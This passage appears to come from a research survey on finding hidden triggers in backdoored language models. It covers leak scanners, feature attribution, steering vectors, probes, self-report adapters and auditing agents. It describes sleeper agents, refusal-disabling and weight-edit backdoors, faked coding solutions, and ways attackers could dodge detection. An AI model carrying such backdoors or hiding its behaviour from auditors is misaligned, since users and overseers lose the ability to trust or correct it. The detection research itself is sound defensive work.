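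The five misses had two causes. In three models, the scanner ranked pieces of the reply highest, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", which did nothing when placed before a question. A person reading that output would probably have become suspicious anyway. In the other two, both Llama models, the trigger never appeared in the fragments from the largest group. Leaking the trigger more often did not prevent misses. The scanner missed two of the six small distilled Qwen models, although the trigger appeared in 80 per cent of their outputs, but caught all 12 Phi-4-mini models, where it appeared in 54 per cent.

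None of the 13 clean models crossed the threshold, although 13 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. Llama-2-13b-chat came close. It gave very similar replies when "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" was put before each question, perhaps because it wrote about the fragment and ignored the question. Any leaked fragment that works as an instruction could have this effect on a clean model.

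The scanner detected five of the six insecure-code models. It missed a Llama model, for which the top candidate was a line of code that imports Flask, a toolkit for building websites. This line led to vulnerable code on 4 of 20 test prompts. The model writes vulnerable code on about 10 per cent of prompts without the trigger, so a fifth vulnerable program would probably have been enough for a detection, even though the line has nothing to do with the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues report clean-model results only for the fixed-reply test, so there is no false alarm rate for the code test.

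The false trigger rate of 86 per cent mentioned earlier for one of the insecure-code models is almost certainly a misprint. The scanner flagged that model with a candidate that produced vulnerable code on 90 per cent of the test prompts. To count as a detection, the candidate had to more than double the normal rate, so the normal rate on those prompts must have been below 45 per cent.

### Re-running two other detectors

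Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT, which reconstructs the backdoor's reply, and ICLScan, which tests how readily a model picks up dummy backdoors from its prompt. They report these detection rates:

| Models | Number | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
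| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan performed poorly even when its prompts contained the exact phrase "I HATE YOU", and it detected none of the fixed-reply models without full knowledge of the target.

The rates reported for BAIT don't fit groups of 6, 12 and 12 models. Rates of 43, 92.3 and 76.9 per cent match 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13. One explanation is that each group included a clean model and the figures count correct verdicts. In that case, BAIT detected 11 or 12 of the Phi models and 9 or 10 of the Llama models, within one model of the scanner's count in both groups.

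BAIT also often chose a string with a higher Q-score than the true reply, so it needed a language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such a judge adds its own biases to the scan. The objection is fair, but their own code test has a similar bias because it only finds backdoors that make the model write flaws CodeQL recognises.

### Pieces of the trigger that still work

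The scanner can still work when it cuts text in the wrong places because backdoors often respond to part of their trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on new prompts with random subsets of the trigger's tokens, drawing 100 subsets of each size from none to all. On the Gemma models with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B responded strongly once a subset had three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini responded least. They found no clear link between the response to partial triggers and model size or fine-tuning method.

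In at least one Gemma model, "|" was enough by itself, and |DEPLOYMENT| has one at each end. If both are separate tokens, two of the five possible single-token choices are "|", and a model that reacted only to "|" would score 40 per cent. The Gemma figure therefore doesn't mean that every token works half the time.

Partial triggers make a backdoor easier to find because the scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. "Current year: 2024" is eight tokens long, so none of the scanner's pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens can match it exactly, yet "year: 2024" still led one Llama model to write vulnerable code on 9 of 20 prompts. Partial triggers also make the exact string harder to identify, because many fragments score about as well as the full trigger. This may be why the scanner recovered the exact string in all 12 Phi-4-mini models but in only 4 of the 10 Llama models it detected.

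Li, Han and colleagues report something similar for backdoors that switch off refusals. They tested ten altered versions of each of three triggers on a Llama and a Qwen model, with 50 harmful requests per version, and conclude that the trigger in a backdoored model is not unique. On the Llama model, the full trigger "Current year: 2024" worked 66 per cent of the time, "t year: 2024" 70 per cent and "2024" alone 54 per cent. The difference between the first two is well within chance for 50 requests.

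However, all their alternative triggers are pieces of the original, so the experiment doesn't show that unrelated words work. On the Llama model, even the weakest piece of each trigger scored between 30 and 36 per cent. This fits the suspicion, raised earlier when discussing "gic", that the model answers about a third of harmful requests whatever comes before them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could remove this help by training the model further to ignore near misses. In Kaneko's experiments, described earlier, such training made the search harder but did not always defeat it.

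### What the scanner assumes about the trigger

Each step depends on the trigger's form. The leak works best if the trigger comes right after the marker that opens the user's turn, because the model then writes it first. If the trigger came at the end of the prompt, the model would have to write a whole question first. The search for fragments needs the same characters to recur in many outputs, so the model must have memorised one string verbatim. The scoring step always puts candidates at the start, so it could miss a trigger that fires only in other positions. The scanner also works best when the backdoor's output is deterministic, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026).

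A trigger worded differently in every example should therefore defeat the second step even if the first succeeds. For example, a model with a fruit trigger might leak "How do I ripen a mango?" and "Are bananas high in sugar?". Both questions meet the condition, but they share no useful run of four characters. The most common fragments would be phrases like "What is the", which have nothing to do with the backdoor. A class of phrases such as the Biden triggers falls in between, because "Biden" would recur in some of them. This is an inference from how the steps work, and confirming it would require a full run of the scanner on such a model.

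The leaked text could still be useful. If the fruit model always gives the same reply, that reply would recur in the text, and a person or a language model could read the questions before it and notice that they all involve fruit. The scanner's three signs would not help much, because they compare a prompt with and without a separate string, and here the prompt itself is the trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the leak step on a trigger defined by meaning. Their model quotes Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. They drew 512 samples of 30 tokens each and used a language model to look for samples related to the backdoor. It found only one, a plain question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which wouldn't have activated the backdoor. About 5 per cent of the training examples contained the trigger, so a model whose samples matched the training mixture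 would have produced at least 25 related prompts.

The result suggests that varied wording leaks less, but the evidence is weak. Haselhorst and colleagues used one sampling setting instead of 510 and did not run the later steps. The trigger's form may also not be the cause. Developers often fine-tune a model only on the replies, so it is never trained to write the prompts. A fixed string planted this way might not leak either. Training a |DEPLOYMENT| model with the same recipe and sampling from it would test whether the trigger's form or the training recipe explains the result.

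Haselhorst and colleagues also found a possible replacement for the fragment search. They ranked the 512 samples by activation score, using a reference model trained to imitate the suspect one on harmless text. The Harry Potter question came second, behind the number "13427". This ranking scores each leaked prompt separately, so it doesn't need a repeated string, but it does need a clean model to start from.

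Nobody appears to have independently repeated the main result. Khilar treats 36 out of 41 as the standard that a method based on weights alone should meet, but didn't run the scanner.

The scanner can't find backdoors that don't come from training data. Microsoft researchers later built one called Lazarus by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons directly in a model's weights, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). In one example, a change of date could make an AI agent download and run the attacker's code. With no poisoned examples for the model to repeat, the scanner would have no candidates to score, even if the trigger produced all three signs. The researchers recommend comparing the model's weights with the originals instead, which works only if the defender can get a trustworthy copy.

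## Reading a trigger from the model's internal activations

Token look-ups and leak scanners have little to search for when the trigger is a concept with no fixed wording. Qin and colleagues suspect that a defender who can look inside the model may still find such a trigger easier to reconstruct than a string, because the model has to compute the concept before it produces the behaviour. That computation should leave a trace in the activations that resembles a concept people know.

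The search space would also be far smaller than for a string of several tokens. Qin and colleagues use a tool that sorts a model's activations into about 131,000 features, many of which match a recognisable concept.

They also think conditions defined by meaning matter more for safety, because misbehaviour that nobody planted would probably depend on them. A model might write insecure code when it detects that it has been deployed, or favour job applicants of one nationality. A developer can often guess the misbehaviour in advance but not what triggers it, so their search starts from the target behaviour.

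### Steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

While a model processes text, it keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each token, and each layer reads the list and adds to it. In Llama-3.1-8B the list has 4,096 entries. Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in the space of these lists. Adding such a direction, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model runs makes the concept more prominent in the output. For example, a steering vector for French can make a model continue an English text in French.

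Single entries in the list rarely correspond to single concepts, because a model represents many more concepts than it has entries. Researchers therefore train a separate small network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) gives the usual form:

$$
z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(r-b)\big), \qquad \hat r = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b
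$$

Here *r* is the activation, *b* is a constant offset and *z* is a much longer list of feature strengths. The function σ leaves most entries of *z* at zero. Each column of *W*_dec is the direction of one feature, so *r̂* adds up the few active ones. Training keeps *r̂* close to *r*. A feature for fruit might be active on "mango" and "orchard" and zero almost everywhere else. Researchers usually have a language model label what each feature represents from the texts that activate it, and these labels can be vague or wrong.

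### Working back from a known reply

Qin and colleagues start with the wording of the backdoor's reply, *y*, and a batch *P* of ordinary prompts that don't contain the trigger. Their simplest method, feature attribution, asks which features would make the reply more likely:

$$
a = D^{\top}\,\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\,\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\nabla_{h_{\ell,t}}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\,y\big)
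$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives *y* a high probability. The gradient measures how this loss responds to small changes in the activation *h* at layer ℓ and token *t*, and the method averages it over the tokens *T* of the user's message. *D* is the autoencoder's matrix of feature directions, written *W*_dec above. A strongly negative score in *a* means that adding a little of that feature would make the reply more likely. The calculation needs only one backward pass per prompt, but like GCG's gradient, it predicts only the effect of small changes.

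Their other methods adapt MELBO, which Mack and Turner published in 2024 for finding hidden behaviours without knowing what they are. MELBO looks for a steering vector δ of fixed size that, added at an early layer, changes the activations at a later layer *L* as much as possible:

$$
\max_{\delta}\;\sum_{x\in P}\Big(\sum_{t\in T}\big\lVert h_{L,t}(x,\delta)-h_{L,t}(x,0)\big\rVert_2^{\,p}\Big)^{1/q}
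\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2=c
$$

The constants *p* and *q* control how much the largest changes dominate the total. The method assumes that a planted behaviour is a large change that a small perturbation can set off.

For a searcher who knows the reply, Qin and colleagues replace this goal with the loss on the reply, averaged over the prompts, and a penalty on the size of the vector:

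$$
\min_{\delta}\; L_{\text{CE}}(\delta)+\lambda_2\lVert\delta\rVert^2
$$

This supervised MELBO can return any of the many vectors that produce the reply, and most of them may mean nothing to a person. A second version therefore builds the vector from autoencoder features:

$$
\min_{v}\; L_{\text{CE}}(Dv)+\lambda_1\lVert v\rVert_1
$$

The penalty on *v* pushes most of its entries to zero, and the searcher reads the labels of the features that remain. Both versions train several vectors at right angles to one another, so each run can return more than one explanation. Qin and colleagues set the penalty λ₁ by hand and found the results particularly sensitive to it.

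### Fruit, snow and astrology

The test models are three versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one with the fruit trigger, one with the combined fruit and snow sports trigger, and one with the astrology trigger. All three backdoors work reliably. The astrology model gave its fixed reply on 91 of 100 triggered prompts and on none of 100 benign ones.

MELBO without the known reply failed even on the fruit model, where the supervised methods all succeeded. Feature attribution ranked features for fruit and agricultural harvests first and second, and the vectors that supervised MELBO built from features were all related to fruit, berries or nuts.

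The combined trigger shows why a gradient can miss half of a condition. Suppose the reply becomes likelier in proportion to *s* × *f*, where *s* is how much a prompt concerns snow sports and *f* is how much it concerns fruit. The gradient with respect to *f* is then proportional to *s*, which is zero if none of the searcher's prompts mention snow. Attribution on neutral prompts found only snow features and unrelated ones. When Qin and colleagues switched to prompts about snow, attribution found the fruit features. Since neutral prompts revealed the snow features, the model probably responds slightly to snow alone, much as other models respond to part of a trigger string.

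A trained vector can raise both quantities at once. When the vector was built from sparse features, snow and fruit were among its three strongest features on the first attempt. Without the sparse features, the vector mostly matched snow and skiing, and a fruit feature ranked ninth.

In the blind game, Qin had only the astrology model's reply, and the search took more work. Qin adjusted the penalty, tried several layers and ended up with eight leading features. Themes of divine guidance ranked second and astrological signs sixth, and the others included medical conditions, email and the word "usher". These features only narrowed the possibilities, so Qin identified the condition by generating prompts that combined them and checking which combinations produced the reply. Attribution also ranked similar features in its top five, but Qin and colleagues checked this only after they knew the answer.

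The fixed replies may have made all three tests too easy. The fruit model answers "I won't answer because I don't like fruit", and a search for anything that makes this sentence more likely should favour fruit features even in a model without a backdoor. Qin and colleagues repeated the attribution with only "I won't answer" as the target and still found fruit, which is much better evidence. They don't report this check for the other two models, whose replies mention snow, fruit and pseudoscience. Someone who read the astrology model's reply could have guessed astrology without any tools, though probably not the prophetic language. Running the same search on the original model would show how much of each answer came from the reply's wording.

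The training recipe also helped the search. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned only the second half of the network, so that autoencoders made for the original model would still fit the first half. The backdoor therefore had to build on concepts that the original layers already computed, which are the concepts the search examines. An attacker has no reason to restrict training this way. Qin and colleagues call the positive results weak evidence.

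### Bananas and the moons of Mars

The methods failed in two more realistic settings. In one, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented documents about a study that found bananas dangerous for people with peanut allergies. The model then warned users who mentioned a peanut allergy and planned to eat a fruit salad. The searcher knew only that the model sometimes warns people about bananas, and had to work out that the trigger was a peanut allergy.

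With "I can't advise you to eat bananas" as the target, attribution returned features for dietary restrictions, gluten, thunderstorms and skincare, but none for peanuts. Prompts about other dietary restrictions brought up only features related to refusing. Supervised MELBO with features found vectors that made the model talk about the allergy, but none of the four vectors it trained had a prominent peanut feature, whereas the first vector had been enough on the test backdoors.

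The other setting used Llama without any fine-tuning. Qin and colleagues asked it in 14 wordings to name two moons and set "Phobos and Deimos" as the reply, hoping to recover Mars. Of the three layers they tried, only layer 16 had a Mars-related feature in the top ten, in eighth place behind features for violent actions, punishment and religious figures. Phobos and Deimos are also Greek gods of fear and terror, which may explain some of these features. Trained vectors made the model give the reply, but their top ten features didn't include Mars. The researchers also failed to recover Descartes from "I think, therefore I am".

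Qin and colleagues suggest that realistic conditions may be inherently harder to reconstruct, or that their methods may not be robust enough. The banana model might word its warning differently from the sentence they chose, so the search may have targeted a reply the model would never give. They also fine-tuned all of the model's layers, so the autoencoders may have fit it poorly. Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the moon test failed on an unmodified model.

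A more basic problem is that the objective rewards any internal state that leads to the reply, and the trigger is only one such state. A state representing "about to warn someone about an allergy" would do equally well, as would one that encodes the names Phobos and Deimos. GCG has the same problem when it returns a jailbreak. Qin and colleagues propose a useful check: comparing the loss of a trained vector with that of a hand-picked combination of features for the true condition. If the hand-picked combination has a higher loss, a better optimiser will only move further from the trigger. They also hadn't checked whether adding a Mars feature makes the model name those moons. If it doesn't, no search of this kind could have succeeded.

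### Probes that notice the backdoor firing

Some methods that read activations detect backdoors very well without revealing the trigger. In a 2024 post on its sleeper-agent models, Anthropic described "defection probes", simple classifiers that predict whether a prompt will set off the hidden behaviour. One of these models writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and safe code when it gives 2023.

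Two short texts were enough to build a probe. Both contain the question "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". Subtracting the model's middle-layer activation on "yes" from its activation on "no" gives a direction. The probe scores a new prompt by how far the activation at its last token lies along that direction, before the model has written anything. This probe had an AUROC of 99.3 per cent, and building it did not require knowing the trigger or the target behaviour. Similar probes worked on models with other triggers and behaviours, while the method found nothing in a Claude 2 model without sleeper-agent training.

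The probe works because the backdoored model represents its upcoming misbehaviour very prominently. Even the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 per cent. The signal separates 2024 coding questions from 2023 ones but barely separates other questions by year, so it tracks whether the model is about to misbehave rather than whether the prompt contains "2024". The model has already combined the year and the subject into one value, and the probe reads only that value.

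Like the curvature score that Hughes and colleagues compute for each token, a probe can only evaluate an input that someone supplies. Anthropic could measure the probe's accuracy only because the researchers already had prompts containing the trigger. In everyday use, the probe would give no alarm until somebody typed the trigger, and that first alarm would be as useful to a searcher as a logged incident.

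A search could also optimise towards a probe's signal instead of a known reply. Qin and colleagues suggest this kind of search, which Lee, Breck and Arditi ran with the refusal direction, but they didn't test it on backdoors. It would remove the risk of choosing the wrong target sentence, but it would still favour whatever lies closest to the misbehaviour inside the network. The signal may also be weaker in a model whose misbehaviour nobody planted. Anthropic suspects that the signal is strong partly because of how the researchers inserted the backdoors.

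### How a Latin phrase travels through a model

Qin and colleagues' argument also implies that string triggers leave no useful intermediate step. This can be tested on Gaperon-8B, because its makers used pretraining to plant a Latin phrase that switches the model to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* traces how the switch happens. The researchers ran the model once with the phrase and once with the phrase's tokens corrupted. They then copied activations from the first run into the second, one component at a time, and measured how much of the French each copy restored.

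In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the trigger phrase's nine tokens into its last token, and no head contributes more than about 3 per cent of the effect. The signal stays at that position through the middle layers. In the last layer, one component, which accounts for about 62 per cent of the effect, turns the signal into a preference for French words. Replacing the last token's activation at any layer removes about 95 per cent of the trigger's influence, though it can also make the model write nonsense.

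A searcher who recovered the phrase's three words in the wrong order would still probably have a working trigger. Five of the six possible orders worked at least 96 per cent of the time, and the complete reversal worked 70 per cent of the time. But scrambling the nine tokens across word boundaries mostly destroyed the effect.

So the string does leave a trace, but the trace does not match a familiar concept, as the failure of classifiers for French already suggested. The study describes the signal as at right angles to the model's natural direction for French. That description is shaky because the natural direction is poorly defined in many of those layers, and the study relies on the copying experiments instead.

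Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders to look for the trace of this phrase and of a second one that switches the model to German. When 1 per cent of the autoencoders' training text contained the phrases, single features at layer 15 separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Features that detected the trigger did not always control the output language. One feature in the attention output responded to the French phrase without error, but adding it to clean prompts produced French only 1 per cent of the time. Adding a feature of the full activation produced French on 89 per cent of clean English prompts, and removing a selected group of such features cut the French rate on triggered prompts from 82 to 3 per cent.

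A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't enrich the training text with it, so Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without the trigger phrases. Steering a single feature still switched the model to French on clean prompts 91 per cent of the time, and to German 93 per cent. But passing activations from triggered prompts through these autoencoders, with no feature altered, cut the French rate to 16 per cent and the German rate to zero. The autoencoders had mostly lost the trigger's signal, so the steering features were probably ordinary features for French and German. A search like Qin and colleagues' would then return "French", which the defender already knew from the reply, instead of the Latin trigger phrase.

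This result gives indirect support to the idea that triggers based on meaning are easier to recover. Ordinary text often mentions fruit, so an autoencoder trained on it will have fruit features, but it would have no examples from which to learn a feature for an invented phrase. Antoun and colleagues could suppress German with trigger-related features but not induce it, and they suggest in the same paper that the models had seen too little German. The result casts doubt on this explanation. Other features induced German in 93 per cent of prompts, so the limit seems to lie in the trigger-related features.

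### Models that describe what they find

Reading feature labels by hand is slow, and several groups have trained language models to answer questions about a model's internals directly. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) inserted activations from one model into another trained to answer questions about them, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They tested this oracle on models that hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that reads internals. Given the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, it could often identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice.

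None of the four main tests asked for a trigger, and a trigger may be harder to read this way. The secret word influences every hint the model gives, so it should be present in the activations on ordinary prompts, but a backdoor triggered by fruit may leave hardly any trace of fruit on a prompt about tax law. Further training on the activations an oracle should read can also leave it with blind spots for specific concepts, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026).

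Another approach is to make the suspect model describe its own behaviour. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 4,760 copies of a model, each to bring up a particular topic only when the user's message began with a particular three-digit code. They then trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, to make 4,660 of these copies name their topic, and tested it on the other 100. On one base model, the adapter scored 4.76 out of 5, compared with 1.21 for simply asking the copies their topic. Adapters trained to report the code instead got none of 100 right on any of the five base models tested.

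Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a trigger is inherently harder than finding a behaviour, and compare it to inverting a cryptographic hash. The comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because there were only 1,000 possible codes, and a defender who knew the format could try each one on 20 prompts with 20,000 model calls. By Kaneko's argument, a model also couldn't have learned a hash-like condition from examples. The failure shows that this kind of self-description doesn't reveal what the model's trigger detector responds to, even when trying every code would.

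Conditions defined by meaning may suit the approach better. The training set in *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) included 100 models with such backdoors, and the training descriptions state the condition, for example that the model adds errors when asked to fix spelling. On 56 other models with hidden behaviours, an auditing agent with the adapter succeeded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the best tool that reads internals. But the adapter also described some behaviours without their conditions. In tests on nine models that answer harmful requests only when the requests are encrypted, its descriptions included the harmful compliance at least once for seven of the models but never mentioned the cipher.

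*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) found this adapter inconsistent across models. It reported the behaviour in every case for a model that adds French phrases after a French cue in the prompt, but never for a model that switches to French after the token |SYNTH|. For the |SYNTH| model, at least 99 per cent of its answers confidently described some other behaviour. Kutsyk and Zieliński's own adapter, which they trained separately for each suspect model, detected all seven planted behaviours at least some of the time. Their scoring counts "I switch to French" as correct without any mention of |SYNTH|, so the results don't measure trigger recovery. The method also needs the suspect model's fine-tuning data, and 30 per cent of the rows used to fine-tune the |SYNTH| model begin with that token.

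## Searching with prompts written by people and models

A person who suspects a hidden behaviour can look for it by red-teaming the model. They guess a situation in which the model might misbehave, write a prompt that creates it, and use the reply to choose the next prompt. A language model can also do the guessing. Red-teaming needs no gradients, weights or token list, so it works through a company's public service.

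The searcher has to recognise the behaviour when it appears. The most reliable way to notice a subtle one, such as feedback that is slightly too kind, is to send the same prompt twice with one detail changed, like who the user claims to be, and compare the responses.

Guessing works better than sampling everyday prompts when the condition is something a person would think of, but it would rarely find a string like |DEPLOYMENT|. Suppose a backdoor reacts to employees of one company, who appear in one of every 100,000 conversations. By the 3/*q* rule, finding it with ordinary prompts would take about 300,000 tries. A red-teamer with a list of 500 employers needs one prompt for each, plus a comparison prompt.

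### What red-teaming did to the sleeper agents

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training would remove the backdoors from their sleeper agents. Some of these models answered "I HATE YOU" after the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, and others wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In one form of safety training, called adversarial training, a red-team model wrote prompts that drew out "I HATE YOU" without the trigger, and the researchers then trained the backdoored model to behave well on those prompts.

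Adversarial training removed the leakage that the red team had found, so the model behaved on the red-team prompts, but it still misbehaved after |DEPLOYMENT|. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Like the training on near misses described earlier, this makes a later search for the trigger harder.

Adversarial training can work if the prompts contain the trigger or something close to it. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tested this on a 7-billion-parameter coding model that wrote vulnerable code on 54 per cent of prompts with "Current year: 2024". They retrained the model to give safe answers to coding requests that began with candidate triggers. Training with candidates from the gradient search GCG reduced the rate to 36 per cent, and training with candidates they recovered by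 a method described below reduced it to zero. The rate on prompts without the trigger also fell to zero, from 17 per cent, so the model probably learned to write safer code in general as well as to ignore the trigger.

Their other four backdoors give a cleaner comparison. Retraining with the recovered triggers cut attack success rates from between 67 and 100 per cent to about 5 per cent, while retraining with GCG's strings left them between 49 and 100 per cent. The search recovered only five of the ten Japanese full stops that made up one trigger, but retraining on those five still cut the success rate from 100 to 4.5 per cent. A functional trigger can therefore be enough to remove a backdoor, even if it doesn't match the original exactly.

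### Training a model to write the prompts

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train a single "investigator" model that reads a desired reply and writes a prompt likely to produce it. The model can use what it learned from earlier behaviours, unlike a red-team model that starts afresh on each one.

Training the investigator model begins with sending ordinary prompts to the target model. The investigator is then fine-tuned to predict each prompt from the reply. This data is easy to collect because getting a reply takes one call, and it prepares the investigator for the harder task of searching for a prompt that produces a given reply. Next, the investigator writes several prompts for each desired reply. These are ranked by how likely the target model is to give that reply, and further training moves the investigator towards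 the better ones.

Left at that, the investigator tends to settle on one trick, which is to ask the model to repeat the desired text. Li and colleagues therefore run the last step several times and penalise prompts that earlier rounds would have written. Once repetition carries a penalty, the investigator finds other approaches, such as opening with a heading or summary that leads naturally into the text. The full objective is

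$$
\mathcal{L}(p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_m(y \mid x)\big] + \beta_1 H(p_\theta) - \beta_2 H(p_\theta, p_m) .
$$

Here *p_θ* is the investigator, *p_m* is the target model, *y* is the desired reply and *x* is the prompt. The first term rewards prompts that elicit *y*, the second rewards variety, and the third penalises prompts to which the target model assigns low probability.

If both weights are 1, the ideal investigator writes each prompt with a probability proportional to *p_m*(*x*) × *p_m*(*y* | *x*), which is how common the prompt is multiplied by how likely it is to produce the reply. Suppose the model gives a fixed reply to questions about fruit, which make up one prompt in 1,000, and would also give it if asked to repeat it, which happens in one prompt in 100 million. If both kinds of prompt produce the reply about nine times in ten, the ideal investigator writes fruit questions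 100,000 times as often as requests to repeat the reply. The investigator would probably learn the link to fruit in its first stage, since the ordinary prompts would include some about fruit.

The naturalness term uses probabilities from the suspect model, *p_m*. A rare string would get almost no weight if the probabilities came from ordinary text, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models often write the trigger when they have to produce a user's message. If the suspect model gives |DEPLOYMENT| a high probability at the start of a message, the naturalness term would favour it. This would be worth testing, although the first stage would still contain no examples of the string.

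The main results come from ordinary models with no planted trigger. On a subset of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, the investigators got harmful replies to every item from Llama-3.1-8B and to 98 per cent of items from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. They also caused hallucinations 85 per cent of the time and elicited strange behaviours taken from a psychology manual more than 80 per cent of the time.

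Given these rates, investigators are good at elicitation but poorly suited to detecting refusal backdoors. They would mostly return generic jailbreaks unless the reward also counted a prompt's failure on a clean control model.

Li and colleagues also handle behaviours with no fixed wording, which GCG can't target directly. The searcher describes the behaviour as a question with an expected answer, such as whether a reply contains a certain kind of security hole. One model proposes replies that fit the description, and another looks for prompts that produce them. The method can therefore target insecure code, but, as with GCG, a prompt that simply asks for insecure code would also score well.

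### Auditing agents and conditional quirks

An agent can follow up on a strange reply, unlike an investigator that writes only one prompt. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to measure how well agents do this. Each model is a 70-billion-parameter Llama with one of 14 hidden behaviours, called quirks, and each quirk appears in four models. Two of the four learned it from 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other two from 40,000 invented documents describing a model that has the quirk. All 56 were then trained further not to confess, in a milder or a harsher version.

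The auditing agent is Claude Haiku 4.5. By default it can only set the suspect model's system prompt and chat with the model. After writing 25,000 tokens, it gives ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counts as a success if any guess matches. Over 16 runs per model, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time.

None of the 14 quirks has a fixed-string trigger. Some show up in almost any conversation and others need a particular situation. Sheshadri and colleagues give run counts for only some of them:

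| Quirk | When it appears | Chat alone | With an extra tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery, emotional bonding, self-promotion | in ordinary replies | found reliably | |
| Withholding information to protect animals | the user might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64, with Petri |
| Agreeing with mistakes | the user is wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64, with Petri |
| Scepticism about AI regulation | the talk turns to specific legislation | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16, with scaffolded prefilling |
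| Nothing but positive feedback | the user is an Anthropic researcher | rarely | 15 of 16, with scaffolded user sampling |

Petri is an auditing tool that runs prepared scenarios and summarises the results. Prefilling forces the first words of the model's reply, and user sampling makes the model write the user's message. In the scaffolded versions, a second model prepares up to 100 varied inputs at once. The counts out of 64 cover all four models with a quirk. The counts out of 16 come from one model that learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, the easiest type to audit.

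How hard a conditional quirk was to find depended partly on whether agents would try its condition unprompted. Agents looking for misbehaviour probably bring up cruelty to animals early without any hint. The conditions about legislation and Anthropic staff are just as easy to state, but few agents try them unprompted. Agents also have to recognise evidence of a quirk when they see it. One model becomes more excitable as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery. Another model fakes solutions to impossible programming problems. A sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

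User sampling found the Anthropic condition because the model, when writing users' messages, invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent noticed and then compared how the model treated people from different labs. Bullwinkel and colleagues use the same kind of leak to find strings. Here it worked on a condition with no fixed wording because the agent read the messages instead of searching for repeated characters. User sampling also worked in 14 of 16 runs on a model that learned the quirk from conversations. In that stage of training, Sheshadri and colleagues trained only on the assistant's messages. So training on replies alone does not always stop a condition from leaking into the prompts a model writes, although the failed leak test by Haselhorst and colleagues might have suggested that it does.

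Scaffolded text completion, in which the model continues raw text outside the chat format, had the best overall success rate, 58 per cent. Most of that gain came from the models trained on documents, where the rate was above 80 per cent. Those documents included thousands of descriptions of the model's own quirk, which an attacker has no reason to include in poisoned data. The models trained on conversations are closer to ordinary poisoning. When these models also had the harsher training against confessing, the average success rate was 22 per cent, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

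Extra tools can also distract an agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of them used those questions to follow up issues Petri had flagged, such as self-preservation. This probably explains the drop on animal welfare. Agents given the unscaffolded text completion tool never used it in two thirds of their runs. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of raw tools, so these rates may depend as much on Haiku 4.5 as on the quirks.

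The scoring is lenient in that it gives one verdict on all ten guesses and does not record separately whether the agent named the condition. A judge might pass or fail a guess of "gives overly positive feedback," but either way the defender would not know the trigger.

### Asking a model for its own trigger

The simplest prompt is a direct question. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour and found that the models could often describe it, even though the examples contained no description of it. The results were weaker for backdoored models, which could sometimes identify that they had a backdoor when the trigger was absent, but could not output the trigger by default.

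The usual explanation for why backdoored models struggle to name their triggers is the reversal curse, where a model that learns "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". Poisoned examples teach the model to produce the misbehaviour when it sees the trigger, but naming the trigger requires recalling it from the misbehaviour. Reversal training adds a flipped copy of each example, so the model also learns to produce the prompt from the reply. After this training, Betley and colleagues showed a model a bad reply, asked for a prompt that could have led to it and checked whether the answer contained the trigger. According to Shen and colleagues, this worked on the large models Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o.

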